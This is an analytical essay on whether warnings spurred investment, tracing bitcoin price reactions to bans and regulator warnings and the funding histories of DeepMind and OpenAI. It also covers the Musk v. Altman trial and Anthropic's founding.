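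Whether bitcoin rose or fell after an official warning or ban depends largely on the end date chosen. In August 2018 five Chinese agencies warned about illegal fundraising through cryptocurrencies. Bitcoin rose 4% that day, and Fortune calculated in September 2021 that it had gained 520% since the warning. But bitcoin first lost about half its value, falling to little more than $3,000 in December 2018. After China's 2021 ban, bitcoin reached about $69,000 within two months, but a year after the ban it cost less than $20,000.

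The bans changed where people traded and mined. *Corporate Finance in the Age of Fintech* (2025) reviews research on China's restrictions of early 2017, after which investors switched to trading bitcoin in other currencies, such as the yen. China still had 46% of the world's bitcoin mining power in April 2021. After a new crackdown that spring, the network's total computing power fell by more than half by early July. It then recovered as miners started up again, though Fortune could not tell whether they did so in China or abroad. *Energy Demand Unawareness and the Popularity of Bitcoin* (2022) concludes that banning and discrediting cryptocurrencies is not enough to prevent people from adopting them. That seems right, but it is a much weaker claim than Lee's.

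The best-known stories about individual critics are also weak evidence that criticism attracted investment. On 12 September 2017 Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, called bitcoin a fraud. It was trading at a little over $4,000, dropped to about $3,000 within three days, and had nearly reached $20,000 by mid-December. But Chinese exchanges announced that week that they were closing on the government's orders, which is a more likely reason for the drop, and the later rise was part of a boom that had begun long before Dimon spoke. The price fell after a similar insult from the investor Warren Buffett, who called bitcoin "probably rat poison squared" in May 2018, when it cost over $9,000. By the end of the year it cost less than $4,000.

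Farzulla's figures imply that abnormal returns over a window of about five weeks vary between events with a standard deviation of around 25 percentage points. The price change after a single remark is therefore weak evidence of the remark's effect unless it is about 50 points or more. Bitcoin was up by about a third a month after Dimon spoke, which is below that threshold.

### Whether buyers listen to regulators

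Prices don't show whether warnings discouraged individual buyers, but the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British finance, asked people about this in a 2021 survey. About one in ten people who had heard of cryptocurrency knew of the FCA's warnings, and 43% of those said the warnings had discouraged them from buying, according to FX News Group's *FCA research shows 2.3 million adults now hold cryptoassets*. Even if they all answered truthfully, the warnings had discouraged only about 4% of the people who had heard of cryptocurrency.

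In *Going beyond ‘capital at risk’*, Delias, Farghly and colleagues (2022) tested whether better warnings would work. They showed 14,250 people mock advertisements for shares and for either cryptocurrency or crowdfunding. Participants then advised an imaginary friend who had saved £16,000 towards a house. People who saw the usual small-print warning, "Your capital is at risk", recommended putting an average of £1,608 into cryptocurrency. Clearer warnings, most of which said that buyers could lose all their money, cut this by £423 to £522. They also cut the share of people recommending any cryptocurrency by 7 to 10 percentage points, though over 60% still recommended some.

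Printing the usual warning in larger type on a red background did not make people think cryptocurrency was riskier, perhaps because 71% of those who saw the warning in small print already rated the risk at least 8 out of 10. But the clearer warnings did make ordinary shares look safer.

This is good evidence that a specific warning can deter people who are already considering a purchase, but we can learn little from it about attention hazards, because every participant had just seen an advertisement. Testing for those would require participants who had never thought about buying cryptocurrency, some of whom would hear about it only through a warning.

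Regulation that follows a warning may attract more money than the warning itself, because it can make a dangerous product look respectable. Belton, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptoasset Regulation and Consumer Decision-Making*, gave 10,817 people an imaginary £1,000 to invest. Those who read that cryptocurrency was unregulated put £137 into bitcoin on average. Those who read that the FCA regulated it put in £12 to £18 more, even when they also read that they would not get compensation if its value fell. In real markets, Auer and Claessens found that bitcoin's price rose strongly on news that a government planned a legal framework designed for cryptocurrencies.

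### Libra and the central banks

In June 2019 Facebook, which had more than two billion users, announced that it would launch a digital currency called Libra with a group of other companies. Finance ministers and central bankers warned that a private company might weaken governments' control over money. Unlike most warnings about bitcoin, theirs were based on the assumption that the technology would work and that a great many people would use it.

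Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, responded that October by appealing to rivalry with China, which he told Congress was moving quickly to launch something similar. But Visa, Mastercard and PayPal had already left the Libra project, regulators kept objecting, and its backers sold what remained in early 2022 without ever launching a currency.

Meanwhile, central banks did more work on their own digital currencies. In the BIS's yearly surveys, the share of central banks working on one rose from 70% in 2018 to 80% in 2019, 86% in 2020 and 90% in 2021. The share running experiments rose faster, from 42% in 2019 to 60% in 2020. An official at China's central bank said in July 2019 that Libra was pushing the bank to step up its own plans. Most bitcoin stories lack contemporary testimony of this kind.

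But most central banks had begun work on digital currencies before Facebook announced Libra, and China's had been studying the idea since 2014. People were also using less cash, and the 2020 pandemic gave governments another reason to want digital payments. Alarm about Libra probably brought some of this work forward by a year or two, and it helped to end Libra itself. China went furthest in replacing private digital money with its own, and was already testing a digital yuan when it banned cryptocurrency transactions in 2021, as Good Morning America (2021) reported.

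Support for central bank digital currencies can reduce cryptocurrency trading. Copestake and colleagues found that trading fell by up to 25% after senior central bankers spoke in favour of them. Auer and Claessens had earlier found no significant effect of such statements on bitcoin's price, but their data ended before Libra, when few people took central bank digital currencies seriously.

### American policy since 2025

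In the United States, by contrast, President Trump ordered federal agencies in January 2025 to stop work on a central bank digital currency. In July he signed a law that set rules for stablecoins, private digital currencies that companies promise to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The law gave legal approval to roughly the kind of private digital dollar that officials had feared in 2019.

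The US government has a financial reason to favor stablecoins, because their issuers hold much of their customers' money in short-term US government debt. Sagawa (2026), in *Stablecoin Shocks*, combined daily news about stablecoins with changes in the value of the two largest, and found that rising demand for stablecoins persistently lowers the interest rates on that debt, which makes it cheaper for the government to borrow.

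In March 2025 Trump also ordered the creation of a Strategic Bitcoin Reserve, which would start with coins the government had confiscated, mostly from criminals. He had said in 2021 that bitcoin seemed like a scam, but in July 2024 he told a bitcoin conference that if America did not embrace the technology, China would. China had already banned trading in it. His change of mind had more to do with an industry that had become rich and politically active than with anyone's warnings.

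In July 2026, more than 16 months after the order, the government still had not decided who would run the reserve (Jones, 2026, *Treasury and Commerce Are Fighting Over Who Gets to Run America's Bitcoin*). A bill to establish it in law reached the House of Representatives that November, when bitcoin had just climbed back above $60,000 (Coinspeaker, 2026, *BTC News Today*). That was about half its price in October 2025, so official support has not predicted the price any better than official hostility did.

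The latest warnings about bitcoin are that quantum computers might one day break the cryptography that protects it. Shubnell (2026), in *Saylor says Bitcoin remains secure against quantum threats*, reported on 6 December that shares in Strategy, a company that holds a huge amount of bitcoin, had fallen nearly 20% in a week. Its unrealised losses on bitcoin had reached about $23 billion, and its chairman, Michael Saylor, was assuring people that the currency was still secure. Investors have an obvious reason to sell when warned that bitcoin might stop working, but they may also have sold because of Strategy's losses, so the fall does not show how many were responding to the warning.

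## DeepMind: founders and early investors who met through the AI risk community

DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in January 2014, had only a handful of early investors, and several have explained why they invested. Their motives are therefore easier to study than those of the millions of people who have bought bitcoin. Two of the DeepMind investors, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, also gave money to the institute of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was among the first to warn that AI might wipe out humanity. Smoking Robot recounts that in February 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", partly by helping DeepMind get funded. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can.

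### The Singularity Institute and its summits

In July 2000 Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The singularity is a predicted moment when machines begin improving themselves faster than people can follow. The institute began as a plan to build AI; according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (the institute's later name), its first stated mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Over the next three years Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligent machine would not necessarily share human morals, and that giving it those morals would be hard. The institute still did not give up on building AI, and in 2008 it made a grant that helped start OpenCog, an open-source attempt at general AI.

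Few people outside this circle discussed the danger. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, a leading textbook, did not mention friendly AI or cite Yudkowsky until its third edition, in December 2009.

Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, began to support the institute in the winter of 2005–06 by matching $100,000 in donations. He joined its board of advisers in February 2006, and in May the institute held its first Singularity Summit, at Stanford. Thiel and his foundation remained important donors until 2015.

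The summits attracted at least as many enthusiasts as worriers. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* lists talks from 2010 with titles such as "AI against Aging" and "Replacing Our Bodies". Thiel, one of the enthusiasts, said at the 2009 summit that his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive, rather than a robot uprising, because the world needed new technology to hold off economic decline.

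### How the founders reached Thiel

Shane Legg, a New Zealander, came to the subject through theory. His doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), studies idealised agents that learn to act well in environments they know nothing about. No real computer could run such an agent, but one can prove that no general-purpose program will outperform it, so it offers a precise definition of an extremely intelligent machine. The Singularity Institute awarded Legg a prize for his work. He also called AI the "no.1 risk for this century" in an interview with LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky had started.

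Legg met Demis Hassabis at University College London. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and game designer, had gone there to study neuroscience. They planned a company with Mustafa Suleyman, whom Hassabis had known since his school days. In 2010, Hassabis pitched it to a few venture capitalists with a plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. "People were quite confused," he recalled in a conversation that McDowell (2026) reports.

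Hassabis thought Thiel might be less confused. Hodson reports that Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to the Singularity Summit, and that he spoke there in August 2010 mainly to get a minute with Thiel. According to the newsletter Millicosm's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the summit, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) also credits Yudkowsky with the introduction, but places the conversation at a party in Thiel's San Francisco house.

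Hassabis had prepared for a year and knew that Thiel loved chess. According to Business Insider, he remarked that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although they have the same value. Thiel invited the founders back the next day, and his firm, Founders Fund, agreed to invest £1.4 million (about $2.25 million). Hodson puts the whole round at £2 million, so Founders Fund supplied 70% of it.

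None of the accounts suggests that Thiel invested because he was afraid of AI. According to Shortform's summary of an interview with Mallaby, Luke Nosek was the Founders Fund partner who argued for DeepMind when most people considered AI a dead end. Thiel encouraged his partners to make such contrarian bets. His own doubts were about geography. Another *Book Review* of Mallaby's biography quotes him comparing investing in British AI to investing in Cambodia.

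Thiel's later remarks make fear an even less likely motive. The New Statesman (2025) quotes him as saying that "regulating AI hastens the antichrist". *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*, the Washington Free Beacon's review of Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, describes Thiel as a mentor to both Altman and Yudkowsky and quotes him calling the pessimists "black-pilled and Luddite". He had funded Yudkowsky's warnings for about ten years, but seems to have valued the institute more for its interest in powerful AI than for its fear of it.

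### Why Tallinn and Musk invested

Yudkowsky's warnings persuaded Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had made a fortune from Skype. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) reports that he was sceptical until he spent four hours with Yudkowsky at a San Francisco airport restaurant in March 2009. He was convinced by the argument about recursive self-improvement, which is that a machine able to improve its own design will produce a version that is better at making the next improvement, and people may soon be unable to switch it off.

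In the winter of 2010–11, Tallinn and another donor matched gifts to the Singularity Institute, up to $125,000. In August 2011 he told a conference of physicists in Copenhagen that machines smarter than people would wipe us out, as *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011) reported the next day. In the same few years he invested in DeepMind and became one of its directors.

Tallinn has said that he took no part in DeepMind's first funding round, correcting some histories that call him a founding investor alongside Thiel. By his account, his investment fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. That stake was worth a little over $6 million at the price Google paid.

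Tallinn told Semafor that his aim was "to displace money that doesn't care" and so to steer AI companies towards safety. This works only if an indifferent investor would otherwise have supplied the money, in which case Tallinn gained some influence without speeding the company up. If nobody else would have invested, his money funded additional AI research. Either effect must have been small with a 1% stake, although a director can have more influence than his shareholding alone would give him. By 2023 Tallinn had invested more than $100 million in over 100 companies, and thought the plan had failed. He complained that AI companies were privately worried but publicly avoided any step that would address the problem.

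Musk is the other investor who gave the danger as his reason. In 2012 Hassabis told him that AI might follow people to Mars, and Musk then invested $5 million. Their connection came through Thiel's business contacts more than through Yudkowsky's circle. They met at a conference organised by Founders Fund, which had also invested in Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Hassabis arranged a tour of the SpaceX headquarters, and they talked over lunch in the cafeteria. Metz and colleagues report that Musk broke his informal rule against investing in companies he did not run.

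They also describe Hassabis as working his way into Musk's circle. He may well have both believed his warning and seen that it would interest a rich listener.

The founders saw no contradiction between warning about AI and planning to build it. They believed that understanding the risks made them the right people to do the work. Suleyman said the goal was to reduce the harms, not to eliminate or pause the technologies.

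### The sale to Google

In autumn 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto published results in deep learning, in which a program made of many layers of simple units learns from large amounts of data. Their program recognised everyday objects such as dogs and cars with an accuracy that surprised other scientists. Baidu, a Chinese internet company, offered the three $12 million to join. Hinton decided to hold an auction instead. DeepMind entered but soon dropped out, and Microsoft left at $37 million or a little above. Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million because he and his students wanted to work for Google.

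Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he considered the best protection against dangerous uses of its work. According to Metz and colleagues, the competition for researchers convinced him that he had to sell.

Other accounts give different reasons. The LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine* describes DeepMind as gradually running short of money, with a founder who hated raising it. By late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing because DeepMind had become too expensive and, he thought, too mainstream. Hodson reports instead that DeepMind had plenty of cash and planned to fund its research by designing games. These accounts could all be true, since a company can have enough money to pay its current staff but not enough to match Google's offers to them. Blockworks quotes Mallaby as saying that DeepMind was spending $260 million a year on staff not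 long after the sale. That is more than 100 times what Thiel's firm initially invested, and much more than Tallinn and Musk had invested.

Google had its own reasons to buy DeepMind. DeepMind had built a system that learned to play Atari video games, and a demonstration won over Larry Page, Google's chief executive. Page's father had studied neural networks in the 1960s, and Page had said early in his career that he built Google solely to found an AI company. Musk had mentioned DeepMind to him, but given that background, Page would probably have noticed the Atari results anyway. Facebook was also trying to buy the company by the end of 2012. Musk had already argued with Page about whether AI could replace humans, according to Fortune (2023), and he tried to talk Hassabis out of selling.

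Metz and colleagues give the price as $650 million, while Hodson gives it as $600 million. Hodson adds that Thiel and other early investors made a 5,000% return, which would have turned Thiel's $2.25 million into about $115 million.

The founders' worries about AI affected who bought the company. They insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI it built. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered the founders more money but refused these conditions, and Google accepted them. One of Hodson's anonymous sources says that a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement gave the board legal control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might exist. Another says that all three founders sat on the board, which would have made it less independent.

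The board first met on 14 August 2015, about 19 months after the purchase, in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX. The military condition did not last. In 2026 Alex Turner, a researcher who resigned from the company, described trying and failing to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons.

### What depended on the risk community

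Hassabis would almost certainly have tried to build general AI even if he had never heard of Yudkowsky. In 1997, three years before the Singularity Institute existed, he told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day write a program to beat the best human at Go. Charles Matthews, who taught him the game at Cambridge, recalled that Hassabis at 20 already had a plan for what he needed to do before he could work on AI at the level he wanted. Hassabis then ran a games company, which Matthews thinks he founded to learn management, and studied the brain for his doctorate. He met Legg at a university, so the risk community did not bring them together.

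The introduction to Thiel is the step most likely to have failed. But Hassabis had picked out Thiel long before the summit, and their conversation about chess won him a second meeting. He might have found another way to reach Thiel, a well-known investor who said publicly that AI was arriving too slowly. Still, the institute organised the summit, gave Hassabis a place on the programme and, through Yudkowsky, introduced him to Thiel. It now regards its role with ambivalence or regret.

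DeepMind would have had trouble replacing its first funding in 2010. It had no product, its investors might have had to wait decades for a result, and it was in London, which American investors disliked. Neuron Makers, an online history of AI, calls the plan "close to unfundable" by the usual standards of venture capital. But it also names the Hong Kong investor Li Ka-shing as a backer, so at least one rich person outside Yudkowsky's circle was willing to invest, though perhaps only after Thiel had. The amount was also small enough for a single wealthy enthusiast to cover.

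Money would have been much easier to find by the end of 2012. Google had just paid about 20 times Thiel's investment for Hinton and two students, whose results did not depend on DeepMind's work. If Thiel had refused in 2010, Hassabis would probably have found money within about two years, or taken a job at one of the companies bidding for researchers. DT Next writes that Google owes some of its AI success to Yudkowsky. That is fair if it means he helped DeepMind start when it did, but Google was already buying the best researchers it could find.

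A two-year delay could still have mattered a great deal to DeepMind itself. Hodson suggests that DeepMind's greatest achievement may have been hiring and keeping talented people early, many of them from Europe, where Google and Facebook were not yet looking. A company that started in 2012 would have had to outbid Google for the same people.

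## OpenAI: a lab founded in answer to a feared rival

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Two of its founders, Musk and Altman, had recently said in public that AI might destroy humanity. Musk later sued his co-founders, and the lawsuit made many of the founders' emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these emails. The emails are better evidence of motive than the later interviews that historians of DeepMind mostly rely on, because the founders wrote them while still deciding what to do.

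### From Bostrom's book to Altman's email

In July 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argues that people may be unable to control a machine much more intelligent than themselves. Musk began to warn the public about the same danger that year. According to *Superintelligence FAQ*, he called superintelligence "our greatest existential threat" and gave $10 million to study it. He made the gift in January 2015, after the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research to keep AI safe and beneficial. At first, then, the alarm led Musk to fund safety research rather than a new AI developer.

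Altman was running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups and advises them. In two blog posts, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* dates to February 2015, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and that Bostrom's book was the best thing he had seen on the subject. He thought such intelligence was probably decades away, but added that researchers might be a single algorithm short of it, a strong feasibility signal. He wanted governments to monitor companies' progress, require safeguards and fund groups that complied. Some people feared regulation would let another country build it first, but Altman thought American companies were too far ahead for a little regulation to matter.

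On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Musk with a different plan. He wrote that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI" with many of the 50 or so best researchers. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would earn what they might at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

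This is close to the middle range of Grace's game, in which a player who thinks a weapon is dangerous will still build it if the other player is building one. Altman had not changed his mind about the danger since February, but he now assumed that Google would go ahead whatever he did, which made abstaining look pointless. He had better grounds for this assumption than Bush had for fearing a German bomb in December 1942, since Google's DeepMind really was trying to build general AI.

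Altman still supported regulation, but put the laboratory first. In June he told Musk that he would hold back a letter calling for regulation until the laboratory was under way, partly because he expected more people to support it then. He also offered to leave Musk's name off the letter, and Musk agreed to everything.

### An objection from DeepMind

The founders' remedy did not fit Bostrom's warning very well. Elektor's *OpenAI* quotes Altman as saying at the laboratory's launch that AI should be freely available to everyone and not belong to a single entity a million times more powerful than any human. Sharing AI might stop one company from dominating the world, but it would not help if nobody could control it.

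Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) made this objection six days after the launch. It criticized people on both sides for discussing who would use a superintelligence, as if it could be used like a microwave. It argued that if anyone could control the first one, even a villain, that would be far better than people had a right to expect.

Hassabis sent the post to Musk on 2 January 2016 and told him that OpenAI's approach might increase the risk to the world. Hassabis ran the rival laboratory, so he had an interest in discouraging OpenAI, but his objection was serious. Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher whom OpenAI had just hired from Google, replied to his colleagues that they could share less of the science as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, at least for recruitment. Musk agreed, replying "Yup."

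### Hiring against DeepMind

Altman first hoped to raise about $100 million. In November 2015 Greg Brockman, another founder, sent Musk a draft of the announcement, and Musk replied that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever others didn't give.

On 8 December Musk sent Altman a new opening for the announcement and explained, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." In it he promised to spread the benefits of AI widely and admitted that the pay would be low. Neither Musk's draft nor Altman's revision mentioned that AI might kill everyone. Although fear had helped persuade the founders to start the laboratory, they did not plan to lead with it when appealing to researchers.

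OpenAI announced its launch on 11 December. That morning Altman had heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI a massive counteroffer the next day, and he asked Musk whether he could raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. OpenAI had originally offered its founding team $175,000 each. The day after the launch, it added $100,000 to each offer and asked the team to promise to ignore all counteroffers. In February 2016 Brockman sent Musk a list of what OpenAI and its competitors were paying.

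| Who | Employer | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Founding team | OpenAI | $275,000, plus Y Combinator stock |
| New recruits | OpenAI | $175,000, plus a bonus of about $125,000 |
| John Schulman | DeepMind (offer) | $250,000 in all |
| Researchers in general | Apple (offers) | $550,000 in cash |
| Ian Goodfellow | Google | $165,000, plus $600,000 in stock |
| Andrew Tulloch | Facebook | $800,000, much of it in stock |
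| Wojciech Zaremba | Facebook (spoken offer) | about $1.25 million |

Musk told Brockman to go higher, because OpenAI would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". He added that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". A few days earlier, he had guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating a real artificial mind would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and had asked his colleagues to give OpenAI a strong sense of urgency.

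Many of the people OpenAI wanted already worked on AI at Google or Facebook, or had offers to, so hiring them did more to change their employer than to increase the number of people working on AI. Companies were also competing for researchers before OpenAI existed. Google had paid $44 million for Hinton and two students, one of them Sutskever, nearly three years before the launch, and in 2016 Facebook was paying some researchers far more than OpenAI was. But OpenAI added another bidder for the best researchers, and its main backer wanted them to hurry.

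### A billion dollars announced, $133 million received

OpenAI reported in March 2024 that the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Tax filings show a total of $133.2 million through 2021, about 13% of the announced sum, according to TechStory. Y Combinator's research arm, one of the donors named in 2015, never gave anything. Musk tweeted in 2023 that he had donated about $100 million, but AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts his contribution at $38 million.

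That is still almost four times what he gave for safety research in January 2015. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* adds that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Together these two donors gave about half of everything the nonprofit received. So people who were worried about AI provided a large part of the early money for a laboratory whose mission, as stated in Altman's June 2015 plan, was to create the first general AI.

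OpenAI's nonprofit raised little by the industry's standards. DeepMind spent $260 million a year on staff, nearly twice what the nonprofit raised in its entire existence.

The founders decided they needed much more money because of their own research. In 2017 OpenAI was training a program to play the video game Dota 2, and found results improved as it added computers. Sutskever told Musk that July that OpenAI needed to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, at a cost of up to $12 million for the hardware and another $5–6 million to run it for a year. He believed that less than $10 billion of hardware would ultimately be enough to build AGI. Musk and the others agreed that they needed a for-profit company to raise such sums, but could not agree who would control it.

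Musk had been giving OpenAI $5 million a quarter. In August 2017 his money manager asked whether to keep withholding the next payment, and Musk said yes, according to Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. He left the board in February 2018. That year OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million and got just under $50 million, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. The major donors included Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, Amazon's cloud business and a trading firm owned by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. In December Musk told the others that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that they should raise billions a year immediately or give up. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a new company that would cap investors' profits.

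### Why Microsoft paid

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI's for-profit company in July 2019, more than seven times what OpenAI's nonprofit had raised. Microsoft announced that the two companies would develop computing systems for large-scale AI on Azure, its cloud service, and that OpenAI would run its services there. Both also promised to keep AI safe and to share its benefits widely. In June, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had written privately to his chief executive that he was very worried about how far Microsoft had fallen behind Google in training large AI models.

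Microsoft's aims had been much the same in 2016, when it offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. The draft terms listed what Microsoft wanted in return: faster progress in deep learning on Azure, a new audience of software developers, and joint publicity. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel nauseous. Microsoft dropped its demand that OpenAI promote Microsoft products, and Musk accepted the deal.

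Microsoft feared losing customers to Google, which gave it a reason to invest in OpenAI whether or not it thought AI was dangerous. The warnings about AI therefore did not directly produce the largest investment in OpenAI's early history, although they had helped to create the lab that received it.

### What the trial added

Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission came to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. He testified, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'", meaning someone who favours humans over digital forms of life (Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). In Musk's account, reported in Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page said that would be fine as long as the AI survived.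 He said he then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and settled on an open-source nonprofit. He also told the court that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI at the time (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)).

Musk's quarrel with Page helps explain why he was receptive, but not why the laboratory began when it did. The two had argued about machines replacing people before Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Altman proposed the new laboratory more than a year later, and his email did not mention Page's opinions. Musk also had a reason to describe OpenAI as the opposite of a profit-seeking company, because his legal case depended on it.

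OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, suggested that Musk's worries about AI grew whenever someone else was in charge of it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Savitt did not dispute that AI might be dangerous. Musk acknowledged that xAI, the AI company he started in 2023, is a for-profit company. Savitt also asked whether anyone else had ever said that Musk's 2015 meeting with President Obama was about AI safety. Isaacson's biography describes the meeting that way, but Isaacson interviewed Musk at length, so it may not be independent evidence.

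Altman testified that the founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI, however good that person's intentions. He had as much reason as Musk to remember it that way, because he was defending his refusal to let Musk take over.

The court did not settle any of this. In an earlier order, quoted by FindLaw, the judge had refused to dismiss the main claims against OpenAI before trial. On 18 May the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its promises (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said of the founders' motives, "It's power" (Axios, *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*). His institute campaigns against the race to build such systems, so he was not neutral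 either.

### Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

In his tweet of 3 February 2023, which Smoking Robot reproduces in full, Altman credited Yudkowsky with accelerating AGI. He gave DeepMind's funding as one reason, but also wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI and "was critical in the decision to start openai". DT Next reports that Altman also suggested Yudkowsky might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize.

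Altman knew why he had started OpenAI, so his testimony about that is some evidence. But Yudkowsky thinks AGI will probably kill everyone, and he had been publicly blaming people like Altman for bringing it closer. Saying that Yudkowsky had done the most to speed it up was an effective way to annoy him, and Smoking Robot reads the post as retaliation. It also suited Altman to share the responsibility with his best-known critic.

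Altman's 2015 writing gives some support to a weaker version of the claim. His blog posts refer to keeping an AI in a box, an idea Yudkowsky had made well known by playing an AI that talks its way out. Altman also thanked Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, for reading drafts. Altman had clearly come across Yudkowsky's ideas before he proposed the laboratory. But the writer he recommended was Bostrom, and the founders' 2015 emails in the archive mention neither man, though they repeatedly mention Google and DeepMind.

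In the same month as the tweet, Altman credited Musk instead, telling him in a text, "I don't think OpenAI would have happened without you" (Fortune, 2026). He was trying to stop Musk from attacking the company, so the text was partly flattery. Both statements could be true, since Yudkowsky may have supplied an idea and Musk the money. Together they suggest that Altman was generous with credit when it suited him. The tweet is reasonable evidence that Yudkowsky's warnings helped to interest OpenAI's founders in AGI, but poor evidence that he did more than anyone else to accelerate it.

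### Fear of AI, fear of Google and ambition

The best evidence that Musk feared AI itself is his November 2015 email to Altman, which Field describes. Musk had hoped to stay in the background but decided to take part openly, even if that left less time for SpaceX and Tesla. If he really believed that AI might be the biggest near-term threat to humanity's existence, he wrote, "then action should follow belief". Altman's private emails are harder to interpret, because he was asking Musk for money and Musk was known to fear AI. But Altman had published the same fears before he asked. He also proposed a safety board whose approval OpenAI would need before releasing anything dangerous, which would be odd if he only wanted to build AI quickly.

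Fear of Google appears more often, and it affected more decisions. Musk first suggested naming the lab Freemind, as the opposite of DeepMind. By December 2016 he thought DeepMind was moving so fast that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake, because OpenAI's staff felt less urgency. In July 2017 he read about China's plans for AI and wrote that China would do whatever it took to get what OpenAI developed, which might be another reason to change course. In January 2018 he told the others that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google without immediate and dramatic action. When he left, he said that Google still needed a serious competitor and that he would build one at Tesla.

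Most of the clear evidence of ambition comes from 2017, when the founders were negotiating over the for-profit company. One proposal gave Musk 51.2% of the shares and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever about 11% each. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces an email that Brockman and Sutskever sent the other two on 20 September. They told Musk that he seemed to want absolute control, and asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered to him and whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. They also admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had influenced their decisions. They had been ready to ignore the question of who would control AGI because they thought their shares were good enough. Brockman's stake is now worth about $30 billion, according to AP.

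Ambition was probably present in 2015 too, since the plan was to create the first general AI. Money is a weaker explanation, at least for the researchers who turned down better offers. Fear of AI and fear of Google are harder to separate, because the second depended on the first. If Musk and Altman had thought AI was just another product, they would have seen Google's lead as a problem for its competitors, not for humanity. If they had feared AI but not Google, they might not have gone beyond what they were doing in early 2015, when Altman was asking for regulation and Musk was funding safety research.

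OpenAI would probably not have existed in this form without the warnings. Musk had no other obvious reason to put $38 million into a nonprofit that competed with his friend's company. Altman might have backed an ordinary AI start-up instead, and Sutskever might have stayed at Google, where he would have done much the same research.

It is less clear how much the new laboratory sped up the field before 2019. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Tesla, thought in January 2018 that OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google on its existing funding. He warned Musk that publishing its research might be making things worse, because Google could easily copy any advance and use it on a much larger scale. Musk had raised a similar worry in April 2016, when he asked Jensen Huang of Nvidia to sell OpenAI one of Nvidia's first new supercomputers. He told Huang that the aim was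 safe AGI, and that he hoped they were not "paving the road to hell with good intentions". Huang promised him one of the first machines.

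## Anthropic and the dispute over whether safety-minded founders sped AI up

OpenAI's founders started it because they did not trust Google to build AI for everyone's benefit. In early 2021, some of OpenAI's researchers, who had come to distrust its leaders, left to found Anthropic. Anthropic's founders included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice president of research, and his sister Daniela, its former vice president of safety and policy. At least nine colleagues joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021).

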